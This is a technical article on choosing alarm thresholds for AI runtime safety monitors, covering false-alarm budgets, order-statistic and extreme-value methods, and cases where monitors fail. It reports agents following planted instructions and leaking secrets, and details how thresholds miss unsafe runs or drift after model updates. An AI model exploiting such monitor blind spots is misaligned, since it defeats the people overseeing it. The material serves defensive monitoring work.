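# Setting alarm thresholds for runtime safety monitors of AI systems from worst observed cases, Bayesian posteriors or governance decisions

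## What an alarm threshold is and where its value can come from

A runtime safety monitor watches an AI system while it operates and can raise an alarm. Chatbots, robots and software agents that use tools all have such monitors. A typical monitor reduces what it observes to a single number, the score, and raises the alarm when the score passes the alarm threshold. For a given scoring method, the threshold determines how many dangerous events the monitor catches and how many harmless ones it interrupts. The threshold can come from the most extreme score on record, a calculation of how probable harm is, or a decision by someone with the authority to set it.

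### From signal to response

Suppose the operator of a chatbot wants to notice when a user may be thinking of suicide. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple design that could do this. A second model, the verifier, takes the conversation so far and returns a probability that it is safe. Subtracting that probability from one gives a suspicion score, which is higher when the conversation looks less safe. (The paper uses the probability itself, so its alarm sounds when the number drops below the threshold.) The monitor compares the score with the threshold after every message and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses it. The response to an alarm is a separate choice. The system might cut off the reply, pass the conversation to a stronger verifier or bring in a human reviewer, and a mistaken alarm does far more harm under some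 of these responses than under others.

The monitor can raise a false alarm on a safe conversation or miss an unsafe one. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe conversations that trigger an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of unsafe conversations that do. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so an operator who wants more detection and fewer false alarms at once needs a score that better separates safe conversations from unsafe ones.

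How many alarms are real depends on these two rates and on the base rate, the share of all cases that are unsafe. For serious harms, the base rate is usually tiny. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the imaginary monitor had a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and checked a million messages, about 500 would be real cases and it would catch 450. It would also flag 9,995 harmless messages, so roughly one alarm in 23 would be real. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the reported figures significantly.

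### What one alarm is counted on

OpenAI also reports that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is three times the share of messages. The criteria differ slightly, and one figure counts users while the other counts messages. The alarm unit is the thing for which an operator counts, and has to handle, one alarm. It might be a message, a task or a trip, and a false-alarm rate means little unless the unit is specified.

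The reason is that false alarms accumulate. Say an agent carries out a task in n steps and the monitor checks each step, with a false-alarm rate of p per check. If the checks are independent, a harmless task gets through without an alarm with probability (1 − p)^n, so the false-alarm rate for the whole task is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Gao (2026) calculates this in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* for a rate of 5% per check. The rate per task is 22.6% with five checks, 40.1% with ten and 64.2% with twenty. An operator who wanted 5% per task over ten independent checks would need a rate of about 0.51% per check.

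Real checks are seldom independent, since whatever made step three look odd is often still there at step four. Gao notes that without independence, the task's rate can lie anywhere between p and n times p (or 100%, if that is smaller). For ten checks at 5%, the range is 5% to 50%, which is too wide to plan with, so the rate has to be measured on whole tasks.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, made such a measurement. In the experiment, one AI agent holds a secret, such as a password-like token, and a second agent presses for it over up to 20 rounds. The monitor is a probe, a small classifier that reads the first agent's internal activations before each of its outputs. Raghav set the threshold so that 5% of calls in harmless control episodes would exceed it. Episodes in which the agent was pressed but never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls, and the formula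 predicts at least one flag in about 69% of them. The actual figure was 59%, because flags cluster in the same episodes, but either rate would make the monitor unusable as an automatic stop.

It could still be useful if a flag sends one call to a reviewer, because the 5% per call is then the reviewer's workload. If a flag halts the agent, the share of episodes with any flag matters instead. Raghav also tried a stricter threshold that would flag only about one harmless episode in twenty, and the share of leaking calls that the probe caught fell from 82% to 21%. Raghav picked that threshold on the test episodes, to show the trade-off, so the 21% is, if anything, too high.

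### Two ways to state the choice

One standard way to choose a threshold starts from a false-alarm budget, the highest false-alarm rate that the operator or an authority will accept. The operator then chooses the threshold with the highest detection rate within that budget. Since reducing the threshold never lowers the detection rate, this is the lowest threshold the budget allows. The operator finds it using a calibration set, which is labelled data kept separate from the test data.

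The other way puts a price on each error. Write q for the probability that this particular unit is unsafe, given everything the monitor has seen. Staying silent costs q × C_miss on average, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. Raising the alarm costs (1 − q) × C_false on average, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. The alarm is the cheaper option when the first product exceeds the second, and rearranging gives the rule: alarm when

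q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should sound at any probability of harm above 1/101, just under 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the same comparison for the decision whether to release a model, where a hundredfold difference likewise means releasing it only when the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than one to a hundred.

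To use this rule, the operator has to convert a score into q, which requires the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a unit with score s is unsafe are the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how often unsafe units produce the score s relative to safe units. The same score can therefore justify an alarm in one deployment but not in another where unsafe units are rarer.

The simple form of the rule also assumes that a correct alarm does no harm and averts the whole loss, which is often untrue. *RESCUE* (2026) studies monitors that stop a robot and restart its task when it seems to be failing. On the first of two robot-control models, the monitor caught 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133, when much of the time was already gone. Given how often the robot failed and how long its attempts lasted, stopping was worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate was below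 1.01%. On the second model, the limit was 0.45%. The monitor's threshold was set for a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, and in testing it produced false alarms on 7.25% and 7.04% of successful attempts. Even a rate of 5% would have been several times too high.

Where would a better budget have come from? Scores cannot supply it. *CURA* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that operate a computer, lists three thresholds for the same score:

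| False-alarm budget | Threshold | False-alarm rate on replay | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.70 | 2.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 16.97 | 6.6% | 42.3% |
| 20% | 5.47 | 15.9% | 60.6% |

The false-alarm rates come from replaying the successful runs of the calibration set, so they are weak evidence about new traffic. Even if they held exactly, an operator could not choose a row from the table alone, because the choice depends on how many needless interruptions one caught failure is worth.

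Monitor scores also can't determine how much weight each kind of error should get. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds for monitors that look for requests to help with cyberattacks on Google's Gemini models. They minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms over ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false alarms over harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Because these weights apply to rates, and ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks, they don't mean that one false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as one miss. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), the weights would treat a single miss as about 1,000 times worse than a single false alarm on ordinary traffic. Kramár and colleagues explain the weights by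 their wish almost never to flag ordinary prompts, which is a good reason.

### An example monitor

The methods are easier to compare in an artificial case where everything is known. In this case, a monitor gives each task one score. Scores of safe tasks follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores of unsafe tasks follow the same distribution shifted to mean 3. One task in 1,000 is unsafe, and missing an unsafe task is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

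A threshold t has a false-alarm rate of 1 − Φ(t) and a detection rate of 1 − Φ(t − 3), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A threshold of 2 flags 2.3% of safe tasks and catches 84% of unsafe ones. In 100,000 tasks, that means about 2,270 false alarms and 84 of the 100 unsafe tasks caught. Given the costs, an alarm is worth raising whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/1,001.

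Real operators know much less. They may have many scores from safe runs but hardly any from unsafe ones, a rough guess at the base rate, and no agreed costs. Methods for setting a threshold differ mainly in which of these missing facts they do without and what they use instead.

### Three sources for the number

To set a worst-observed-case threshold, the operator runs the system in conditions that count as safe, logs the scores and places the threshold at or near the most extreme one. Some versions use a high percentile of the scores instead of the maximum. *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (2026) does this for a simulated walking robot with two thresholds. In undisturbed runs, 95% of scores stayed below about 0.15, and the lower threshold is just above that, at 0.2. For the upper threshold, the paper recommends the upper tail of the scores under the hardest single disturbance available, and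 it uses 0.5 for this robot. The method requires no examples of harm, base rate or cost estimates. It assumes that the recorded operation was safe and that future safe operation will produce similar scores.

A Bayesian threshold comes from the costs of the two errors and a posterior, which is the probability of each hypothesis given the data. A hypothesis can be that a task is unsafe, or that the system is in a particular operating regime. A regime is a set of conditions, such as wet roads or heavy load, under which the scores follow one distribution. *ConfGuard* (2026) presents a monitor for AI agents that advise on machine maintenance, and in some of its tests a machine moves among six operating conditions, with a 5% chance of a switch in each cycle. A Bayesian method would give each condition a prior probability, update it as readings arrive, and use the resulting probability of harm in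 the cost rule. The method takes as given the list of hypotheses, their prior probabilities, a model of the scores under each hypothesis, and the costs.

For a governance-set threshold, a regulator, a standard or an accountable board sets the threshold or, more often, the budget behind it, and engineers find the score that meets it. Existing rules tend to require that someone make this decision but don't specify what it should be. The risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the part published as *Framing Risk* (2023), "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and tells organisations to define a reasonable tolerance where no guidelines exist. The testing paragraph of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 9* text, requires tests of high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" but gives no figure.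 *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that organisations tie monitoring requirements to a system's risk tier, document them, and review them periodically and after model updates. Relying on a governance-set threshold assumes that the deciding body has weighed the harms and the interruptions and has the authority to choose between them.

### Transport and abstention

Any threshold that rests on past scores also depends on transport, the assumption that calibration data and deployment data follow the same distribution. Schirmer and colleagues state it as a condition of their guarantees. It can fail even in a careful experiment. Gao set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm budget on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, but the two main monitors that used activations had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% in testing. For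 the first monitor, Gao calculates that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the two distributions matched. Reusing training data can also break the assumption. When Raghav set the per-episode threshold on the same episodes that had trained the probe, it flagged 29% of new harmless episodes instead of about 5%. *ConfGuard* concludes that calibration data for machines that change regime have to come from the regimes the monitor will meet.

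Sometimes the data cannot support any threshold at the required level, and the procedure should then abstain, which means reporting that no threshold can be supported. Gao did this for a benchmark of agents that operate customer-management software. The benchmark had only 23 independent safe units for calibration, too few for a false-alarm budget of 5% or even 10% at the confidence Gao required. In such a case the procedure sets the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never sounds. Gao reports this as an abstention rather than a false-alarm rate of zero, because a disconnected alarm would also produce no false alarms. Whoever runs the agent still has to decide whether it may operate without a working alarm.

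## The highest safe score on record in tool-using agents

Gao's monitor for customer-management agents ended up without a threshold because its calibration set held only 23 independent safe units. The number it needed follows from a rule that Gao applies to four monitors, each of which has a version built on a probe of a language model's internal activations. The rule is to set the threshold at or near the highest score recorded in safe operation, then calculate how high the true false-alarm rate could still be. That upper limit depends on the number of safe units, not on the model, the probe or the shape of the score distribution.

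### Why 59 safe runs are the minimum

Suppose an operator collects m safe units as a calibration set, scores each one and sets the threshold at the highest score, so that only a higher score raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is zero on the calibration set. It is probably higher over all the safe units the system will ever process, and the operator wants to be confident that it is no more than α, the false-alarm budget.

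Let c be the score that exactly a share α of all safe units exceed. Nobody knows c, but the argument doesn't need its value. If the highest recorded score is at c or above, the threshold is high enough. The budget fails only if all m recorded scores happened to fall below c. Each of them does so with probability 1 − α, so if the units are independent, the chance of failure is

(1 − α)^m.

Write δ for the chance of failure that the operator will tolerate, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The condition is (1 − α)^m ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

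m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For a 5% budget at 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the operator needs 59 safe units. A 10% budget needs 29, a 1% budget 299, and a 0.1% budget 2,995. Since ln 0.05 is almost −3, the number needed at this confidence is about three divided by the budget. Someone also has to confirm that all of those units were safe, which for long agent tasks may take more work than running them. An operator who can't collect 2,995 might instead fit a curve to the top scores and extrapolate past the record, but this requires an assumption about the curve.

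The rule is older than language-model monitors. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, derived it for any classifier that produces a score. They wanted to replace a common practice, which is to pick the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within 5% on the data at hand. They simulated 1,000 data sets and chose a threshold this way in each. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false-alarm rate below 5%. That is what one would expect, because a threshold fitted to sit right at the limit will land on the wrong side of it about half the time. (Readers who check the paper's own examples of the minimum should know that two of them are swapped: it gives 45 for a 10% budget at 95% confidence, where its formula gives 29.)

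### Lower ranks and the Beta bound

With more than the minimum number of units, a threshold at the highest score is stricter than necessary. The operator can lower it to the second- or third-highest score and catch more unsafe units, but there is a limit to how far it can safely drop.

A threshold at the r-th highest of m recorded scores fails to meet the budget if fewer than r of those scores lie above c. Each score lies above c with probability α, so the number above c follows a binomial distribution. With 100 safe units and a budget of 5%, the chance that no score lies above c is 0.6%, the chance that at most one does is 3.7%, and the chance that at most two do is 11.8%. An operator who tolerates a 5% chance of failure can therefore use the second-highest score but not the third.

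Gao writes the same calculation with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. If the scores are continuous, the true false-alarm rate of a threshold at the r-th highest of m safe scores follows Beta(r, m − r + 1). The procedure is then as follows:

1. Sort the m safe scores from highest to lowest.
2. For each rank r, calculate the 95th percentile of Beta(r, m − r + 1). This is the upper bound on the false-alarm rate.
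3. Choose the largest r whose bound is within the budget, and raise an alarm only when a score is strictly above the r-th highest.
4. If even r = 1 has a bound above the budget, abstain.

With 100 units and r = 2, the bound is 4.66%. An alarm requires a score strictly above the threshold, which matters when a monitor's scores come in a few discrete values. Units that tie at the threshold raise no alarm, so ties can only make the true rate lower than the bound.

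A similar but simpler result about records gives a weaker guarantee. If a new safe unit and the m recorded ones all come from the same distribution and no two scores tie, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new unit breaks the record with probability 1/(m + 1). Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) use the general version of this argument in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*. They add one to the number of recorded scores at least as high as the new one, divide by m + 1, and flag the new unit if the result is at most α.

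By this calculation, 19 safe units are enough for a 5% false-alarm rate. But that 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 units the operator might have collected, and the operator has only one. The chance that the threshold from that set has a true false-alarm rate above 5% is 0.95^19, or 38%. Conformal risk control, a family of methods for bounding an expected loss, gives guarantees on the same kind of average. The confidence version, which requires 59 units, is more relevant for an alarm that an operator sets once and leaves in place for months.

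The 1/(m + 1) rule still helps predict false alarms. The chance that at least one of the next n safe units breaks the record is n/(m + n). An operator who sets a threshold from the highest score in 59 safe tasks therefore has an even chance of a false alarm within the next 59 safe tasks.

A small calibration set also forces the operator to set a higher threshold. With m safe units, using the r-th highest score as the threshold gives an average false-alarm rate of r/(m + 1). For a 10% false-alarm budget, the procedure allows the third-highest score with 69 units, for an average rate of 4.3%, and the 28th-highest with 372 units, for an average of 7.5%. The operator with 69 units therefore uses less than half of the budget on average, and loses any extra detections that a lower threshold would have made.

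### Gao's four monitors

In each setting, Gao compared three monitors. One reads only visible information, such as the text of the request, one reads activations, and a joint monitor uses both. In three of the four settings, the monitors are meant to detect something other than unsafe behaviour, so "unsafe" below means only "having the property the monitor is meant to detect".

In Models Under Pressure, the monitor reads a user's input and predicts whether the situation it describes is high-stakes. In the LASR setting, the monitor predicts, before Llama-3.2-3B starts answering, whether it will refuse the request. Both studies test their monitors on existing data.

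The AgentDojo setting is closer to a real alarm. After an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B reads a planted instruction, the monitor scores the next request to the model, and the label records whether the agent then carries out the instruction. Gao ran every case ten times with random sampling and used the case, not the single attempt, as the alarm unit, as if the system were allowed ten tries at the task. A case's safe score is the highest among its safe attempts, and its unsafe score is the highest among its unsafe ones. In testing, 31 of the 82 cases had attempts of both kinds, so each had both a safe and an unsafe score.

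The procedure abstained on ST-WebAgentBench, a customer-management benchmark in which the agent works through a browser. Before each action, the monitor produces a score to predict whether the task will fail. Many tasks are variants of the same template, so the template is the independent unit.

Each threshold in the table below has 95% confidence, and the rates are those of the joint monitor in testing.

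| Setting | Safe units | Threshold for 5% budget | False alarms | Detection | Threshold for 10% budget | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | highest score | 0.7% | 64.2% | 3rd-highest | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| LASR | 372 | 12th-highest | 2.4% | 71.9% | 28th-highest | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 2nd-highest | 0% | 2.6% | 5th-highest | 20.0% | 57.9% |
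| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | abstains | – | – | abstains | – | – |

Gao set a requirement of 80% detection at both budgets before looking at any of these rates. No monitor met it, but they failed for different reasons and need different remedies.

### Too few safe units

On ST-WebAgentBench, the only problem is too little data. With 23 safe units, the tightest budget the rule can support is 12.2% at 95% confidence, or 10% if confidence is lowered to 91%. Tong and colleagues advise users with too little data to relax one of the two numbers. This is legitimate if whoever is responsible for the system agrees to it, but an engineer who quietly changes δ until the rule yields a threshold is changing the safety requirement without that agreement.

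The valid test runs produced 2,237 scored actions from only 28 safe templates, and more scores from the same templates would not have helped. Whether a threshold exists can therefore depend on the choice of unit. When Gao reanalysed AgentDojo with one attempt per case instead of ten, only four of the ten possible choices of attempt left enough safe cases to support a 5% budget.

The monitor on ST-WebAgentBench may well have been good, but evidence about how high safe scores can go was missing. The monitor's activation version had an AUROC of 0.874. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe unit scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counted as half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

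### Scores that overlap

The LASR monitor had plenty of safe units and stayed within both budgets, but it missed more than a fifth of the refusals. More data would have helped only a little. Even a less cautious 5% threshold for the activation monitor, set without the confidence requirement, had a detection rate of only 74.8%. Only a better score can fix this, because too many of the requests that the model refused scored no higher than some it answered.

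The most extreme case is on AgentDojo. One of Gao's secondary monitors, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had the best AUROC on that benchmark, 0.922. But it detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the threshold for a 5% budget, and four at the threshold for a 10% budget.

For example, suppose there are 100 safe units and any number of unsafe ones. Two of the safe units score higher than every unsafe unit, and the other 98 score lower. The AUROC is 0.98, but for 100 safe units and a 5% budget, the rule sets the threshold at the second-highest safe score. Every unsafe unit scores below that threshold, so the monitor detects none of them. The AUROC is high because it averages over all the thresholds an operator could choose, whereas the threshold under a tight budget depends only on the few highest safe scores.

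Part of the gap on AgentDojo arises because the AUROC of 0.922 is based on individual attempts, while the detection rate is based on cases. Measured on cases, the main activation monitor had an AUROC of only 0.803.

If AUROC is a poor guide, training a monitor to maximise it may be a mistake. Gao retrained the LASR monitor to separate scores only in the range where the false-alarm rate is below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. This result is suggestive at best, because Gao had already seen the test results and a similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

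### Test cases unlike the calibration cases

The two main AgentDojo monitors that used activations had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%, about twice the calculated upper bound of 8.9% for their 10% thresholds. The monitor that used only visible information also flagged 20% of the safe cases (15 of 75), so the excess false alarms probably came from the cases rather than from something specific to activations. Calibration and testing used the same agent, code and attack but different user tasks, and this difference may have been enough to cause the excess.

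A low overall false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate in one group of tasks. At the 5% budget, the visible-information monitor raised two false alarms in 75 safe cases, or 2.7%, but both were in tasks that use Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. The rule limits only the rate over the whole mix of tasks. An operator who wanted a 5% limit in each of AgentDojo's four groups would need at least 59 safe cases from each, and more to have 95% confidence in all four limits together.

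The AgentDojo test had only 38 unsafe cases, short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance, so Gao labels it as having insufficient support. The shortfall does not affect the excess of false alarms, which comes from the 75 safe cases.

### Using an old record for a new deployment

If a change in user tasks can double the false-alarm rate, a record from one product should be weak evidence about another. Several experiments have measured how weak that evidence is.

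*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that watches an agent's outputs, its tool calls and the model's confidence in its words. The threshold is based on the highest score in each of a set of healthy runs. Dubey calibrated the monitor on agents using a Qwen model, then used it on agents using a Llama model of similar size, with the same tasks and tools. It raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than chance. Recalibrating on the Llama agents raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the poor results came from using a different agent's normal behaviour as the baseline.

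That failure was noisy, so an operator would have noticed it within an hour. A threshold can also be too high for its new setting, and then the monitor stays quiet. When Dubey applied the monitor to agent runs from another project, it had a respectable AUROC of 0.745, but at a nominal 5% budget it detected only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as random alarms at a 5% rate would have caught.

Changes smaller than a new model can also push safe scores above the threshold. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a classifier that flags an email agent's reply when it copies too much from the records the agent has retrieved, since copying may spread a planted instruction to other agents. Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies and set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score, which would allow at most three false alarms. There were none, so the top four scores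 must have been tied. Xiao then wrote new request templates for the same four kinds of task. The classifier flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies when one model wrote them and 69 when another did. It detected only one of the 19 replies that passed on a working instruction.

The 192 replies in Xiao's calibration set came from 24 request templates, with eight source records for each. If the template is the independent unit, as in Gao's browser setting, the set has only 24 independent units, too few for even a 10% budget.

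Prompt length also affects the false-alarm rate. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. Three designs with false-alarm rates of 1% to 2% on short prompts had rates of 14%, 44% and 82% on long ones. All three use the highest value found anywhere in the prompt, and a longer prompt has more harmless passages that might score high, so the arithmetic of record-breaking also applies within a single prompt. Taking a maximum doesn't always cause such a large increase. The probe they selected for further work also takes one, over short windows of text, and its rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%.

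Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models and kept the probes fixed while the models were updated. After quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of the combinations tested. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43% to 54%. This supports rechecking a monitor after any fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the old threshold still works after quantization. If an update raised every score by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but the false-alarm rate at the old threshold could rise to any level.

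*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and other physical systems, recommends starting a new site with a cautious threshold. This threshold can come from the nearest validated configuration, if there is evidence that it transfers, or from a supervised pilot in shadow mode, where the monitor logs its alarms while another, independently justified protection keeps the system safe.

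The same arithmetic determines how long such a pilot should be. Suppose the operator reuses an old threshold at a new site and wants 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate there is at most 5%. A pilot of 59 safe units is enough if none raises an alarm. A new threshold would need the same number, so the old record saves no data if the operator wants this guarantee. A gross mismatch shows up much sooner. If the true false-alarm rate were 75%, as it was when Dubey changed models, the chance of five safe runs without an alarm would be about one in a thousand.

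### The case for the method, and its weak point

The order-statistic threshold needs only a list of scores from independent safe units, a budget and a confidence level. It requires no examples of harm, which may not be available for harms that have not happened yet. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve or any other known shape. An auditor who has the list can check the threshold by sorting the scores and counting down, and others can use Gao's published materials to recompute the thresholds and test rates from stored scores. When there are too few data, the calculation gives no threshold, so the shortage is hard to overlook.

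However, the guarantee covers only false alarms, and as AgentDojo showed, a threshold can satisfy it and catch almost nothing. It also applies to one threshold at a time, so an operator who calibrates 20 monitors at 95% confidence should be prepared for about one of them to exceed its false-alarm budget.

A more serious objection is that the method treats everything on the list as safe, but an agent run that looks fine to a reviewer may contain an unnoticed theft of data. A good monitor gives that run a high score, which then becomes the threshold. If the run scores higher than 90% of unsafe runs, a threshold at the maximum will miss at least 90% of them. Collecting more data doesn't fix this, because the maximum can't fall as the list grows.

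Bashari and colleagues measured the effect for thresholds set at lower ranks than the maximum, in an image experiment where they deliberately mixed outliers into the supposedly clean data. With a target false-alarm rate of 1% and 5% of the data contaminated, the actual rate was 0.4%. A clean list would have nearly doubled the detection rate. Contamination usually makes the threshold too high, as it did here, but hidden outliers that score lower than normal units pull it down and increase false alarms.

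Bashari and colleagues inspected the 50 highest scores by hand and removed only the confirmed outliers, which recovered most of the lost detection and kept the false-alarm rate at 0.8%. Deleting the top 5% of scores without inspection raised the false-alarm rate to 3.6%, because some of the deleted units were normal and similar units would later set off the alarm. Checking 50 random units and using only those was useless, because 50 clean units can't support an average false-alarm rate below 1/51, or about 2%, and the target was 1%.

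An unusually high score from a run that really was safe has to stay on the list. Its effect on the threshold depends on how many other units there are. With exactly 59 units and a 5% budget, that score is the threshold, and removing it leaves 58 units, too few to set a threshold. With 93 units the rule allows the second-highest score, and with 372 the 12th-highest, so a single outlier moves the threshold by only one place in the ranking. An operator who stops at the minimum of 59 has a valid threshold that depends on one run, so it would be worth having someone read that run carefully.

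## Extreme value theory in drift monitors

The rule that Gao uses sets the threshold at or near the highest safe score. Meeting a false-alarm budget of 1 in 100,000 this way would require almost 300,000 safe units. An operator with 10,000 could still set the threshold at the highest score, but the false-alarm rate would average about 1 in 10,000, ten times the budget. With extreme value theory, the operator fits a curve to the highest scores and extends it beyond the highest one observed.

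Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, recall the North Sea flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. After the flood, scientists had to calculate how high to build dikes so that waves would very rarely top them. Drift monitors, which check whether incoming data still resemble the data a system was built for, pose a similar problem. Their streams can be fast, and at 1,000 readings a second, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means one false alarm every second on average.

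### Peaks over threshold

The operator chooses a high cut-off t and, for each score above it, calculates the excess, which is the score minus t. According to the Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem, the excesses of almost any distribution an operator is likely to meet approximately follow the same family of curves, and the approximation improves as t rises. The operator therefore doesn't need to know the full distribution of the scores.

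The family is the generalised Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an excess is greater than x is

(1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ).

The scale σ determines how spread out the excesses are, and the shape γ determines how quickly they become rarer. At γ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), so each equal increase in x cuts the share of excesses above x by the same factor. Very high scores are more common than this when γ is positive, while a negative γ puts a ceiling on the scores at t + σ/|γ|.

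Suppose N_t of the n recorded scores are above t. The probability of a score above some higher value z is N_t/n multiplied by the probability of an excess greater than z − t. Setting this equal to the target rate q and solving for z gives the alarm threshold:

z = t + (σ/γ)[(qn/N_t)^(−γ) − 1].

As γ approaches 0, this becomes

z = t + σ ln(N_t/(qn)).

Here q is the target false-alarm rate, not the probability of harm in the cost rule. The usual way to estimate γ and σ is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed excesses most probable.

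The theorem doesn't specify how high t has to be. If t is too low, the fit includes ordinary scores that don't follow the curve, and if it is too high, few excesses are left to fit. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026), which applies the theory to a classifier's missed cases, notes that a suitable number of top scores exists but is not straightforward to choose. Siffer and colleagues set t at the 98th percentile.

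### SPOT, the streaming version

Siffer and colleagues built this calculation into an algorithm called SPOT, which updates the threshold as data arrive:

1. Collect about 1,000 initial values, set t, fit γ and σ to the excesses, and calculate z.
2. If a new value is above z, raise an alarm and leave the value out of all later calculations.
3. If it is between t and z, add it to the excesses, refit the curve and recalculate z.
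4. If it is at or below t, only increase the count n.

SPOT treats the unlabeled initial values as mostly normal, so q is the share of the whole stream that should exceed z.

In a test on random numbers from a normal distribution, with a target of 1 in 1,000, the threshold approached the correct value of 3.09 as the stream grew to 15,000 values. This is reassuring, but the test wasn't hard, because a stream of that length contains about 15 values above 3.09. SPOT also monitored recorded network traffic for bursts of connection requests, with a target of 1 in 10,000. It detected 86% of the attack traffic with less than 4% false positives. The target applies to 50-millisecond windows and the false positive rate to individual traffic flows, so the two figures don't conflict.

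### An extrapolation to 1 in 100,000

Suppose an operator has 10,000 safe scores, of which 200 are above t = 2, and estimates σ as 0.5 and γ as 0. For a target of 1 in 100,000, N_t/(qn) is 2,000, and the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × ln 2,000, or 5.8. The record probably contains no score that high, since the expected number is 0.1.

How far can the operator trust this number? Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives the standard error of γ for large samples as (1 + γ)/√N_t, which is 0.07 here. A 95% interval for γ therefore runs from about −0.14 to 0.14. With σ held at 0.5, the thresholds are:

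| Target rate | γ = −0.14 | γ = 0 | γ = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 8.8 |

Inside the record, the shape hardly matters. At 1 in 100,000, it matters a great deal. If γ is really 0.14, a threshold of 5.8 produces about 11 false alarms per 100,000 safe units instead of one. If γ is −0.14, no safe score can exceed 5.6, and the operator who chose 5.8 is missing unsafe units between 4.3 and 5.8 for almost no benefit. (A real fit also has to estimate σ, whose errors tend to go the opposite way from those in γ, so these ranges are only a guide.)

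The formula returns a threshold even when the data are too few to estimate it precisely. From the same 200 excesses, it gives a threshold of 10.4 for a target of one in a billion. Gao's procedure abstains when there are too few data, but with this formula the operator has to add a rule for abstaining, for example when the two ends of the interval would give very different detection rates.

Narrowing the interval for γ to ±0.05 takes about 1,540 excesses, or 77,000 scores at the same cut-off, and the threshold then lies between 5.2 and 6.6. That is about a quarter of the data Gao's rule would need, but the operator has to assume that the curve is right.

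Zhou's experiments show that tail estimates based on few scores can mislead. Zhou used a classifier to score the toxicity of text from language models, then fitted a curve to the top 5% of scores. With 2,000 prompts, which gave 100 excesses, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise γ from 0.69 to 0.97, and both fits passed a goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

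Even the larger sample gave misleading shape estimates at first. The toxicity scores were probabilities, which can't exceed 1, and a score with an upper limit can't have a positive γ. Yet the estimates of γ for the four models were between 0.9 and 1.2. When Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which spread out the scores crowded near 1, and fitted the top 1%, the estimates were between −0.18 and 0. This conversion doesn't change the order of the scores, so a threshold at the highest safe score would flag the same units on either scale, but an extrapolated threshold might flag different ones.

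### Averaging over the possible shapes

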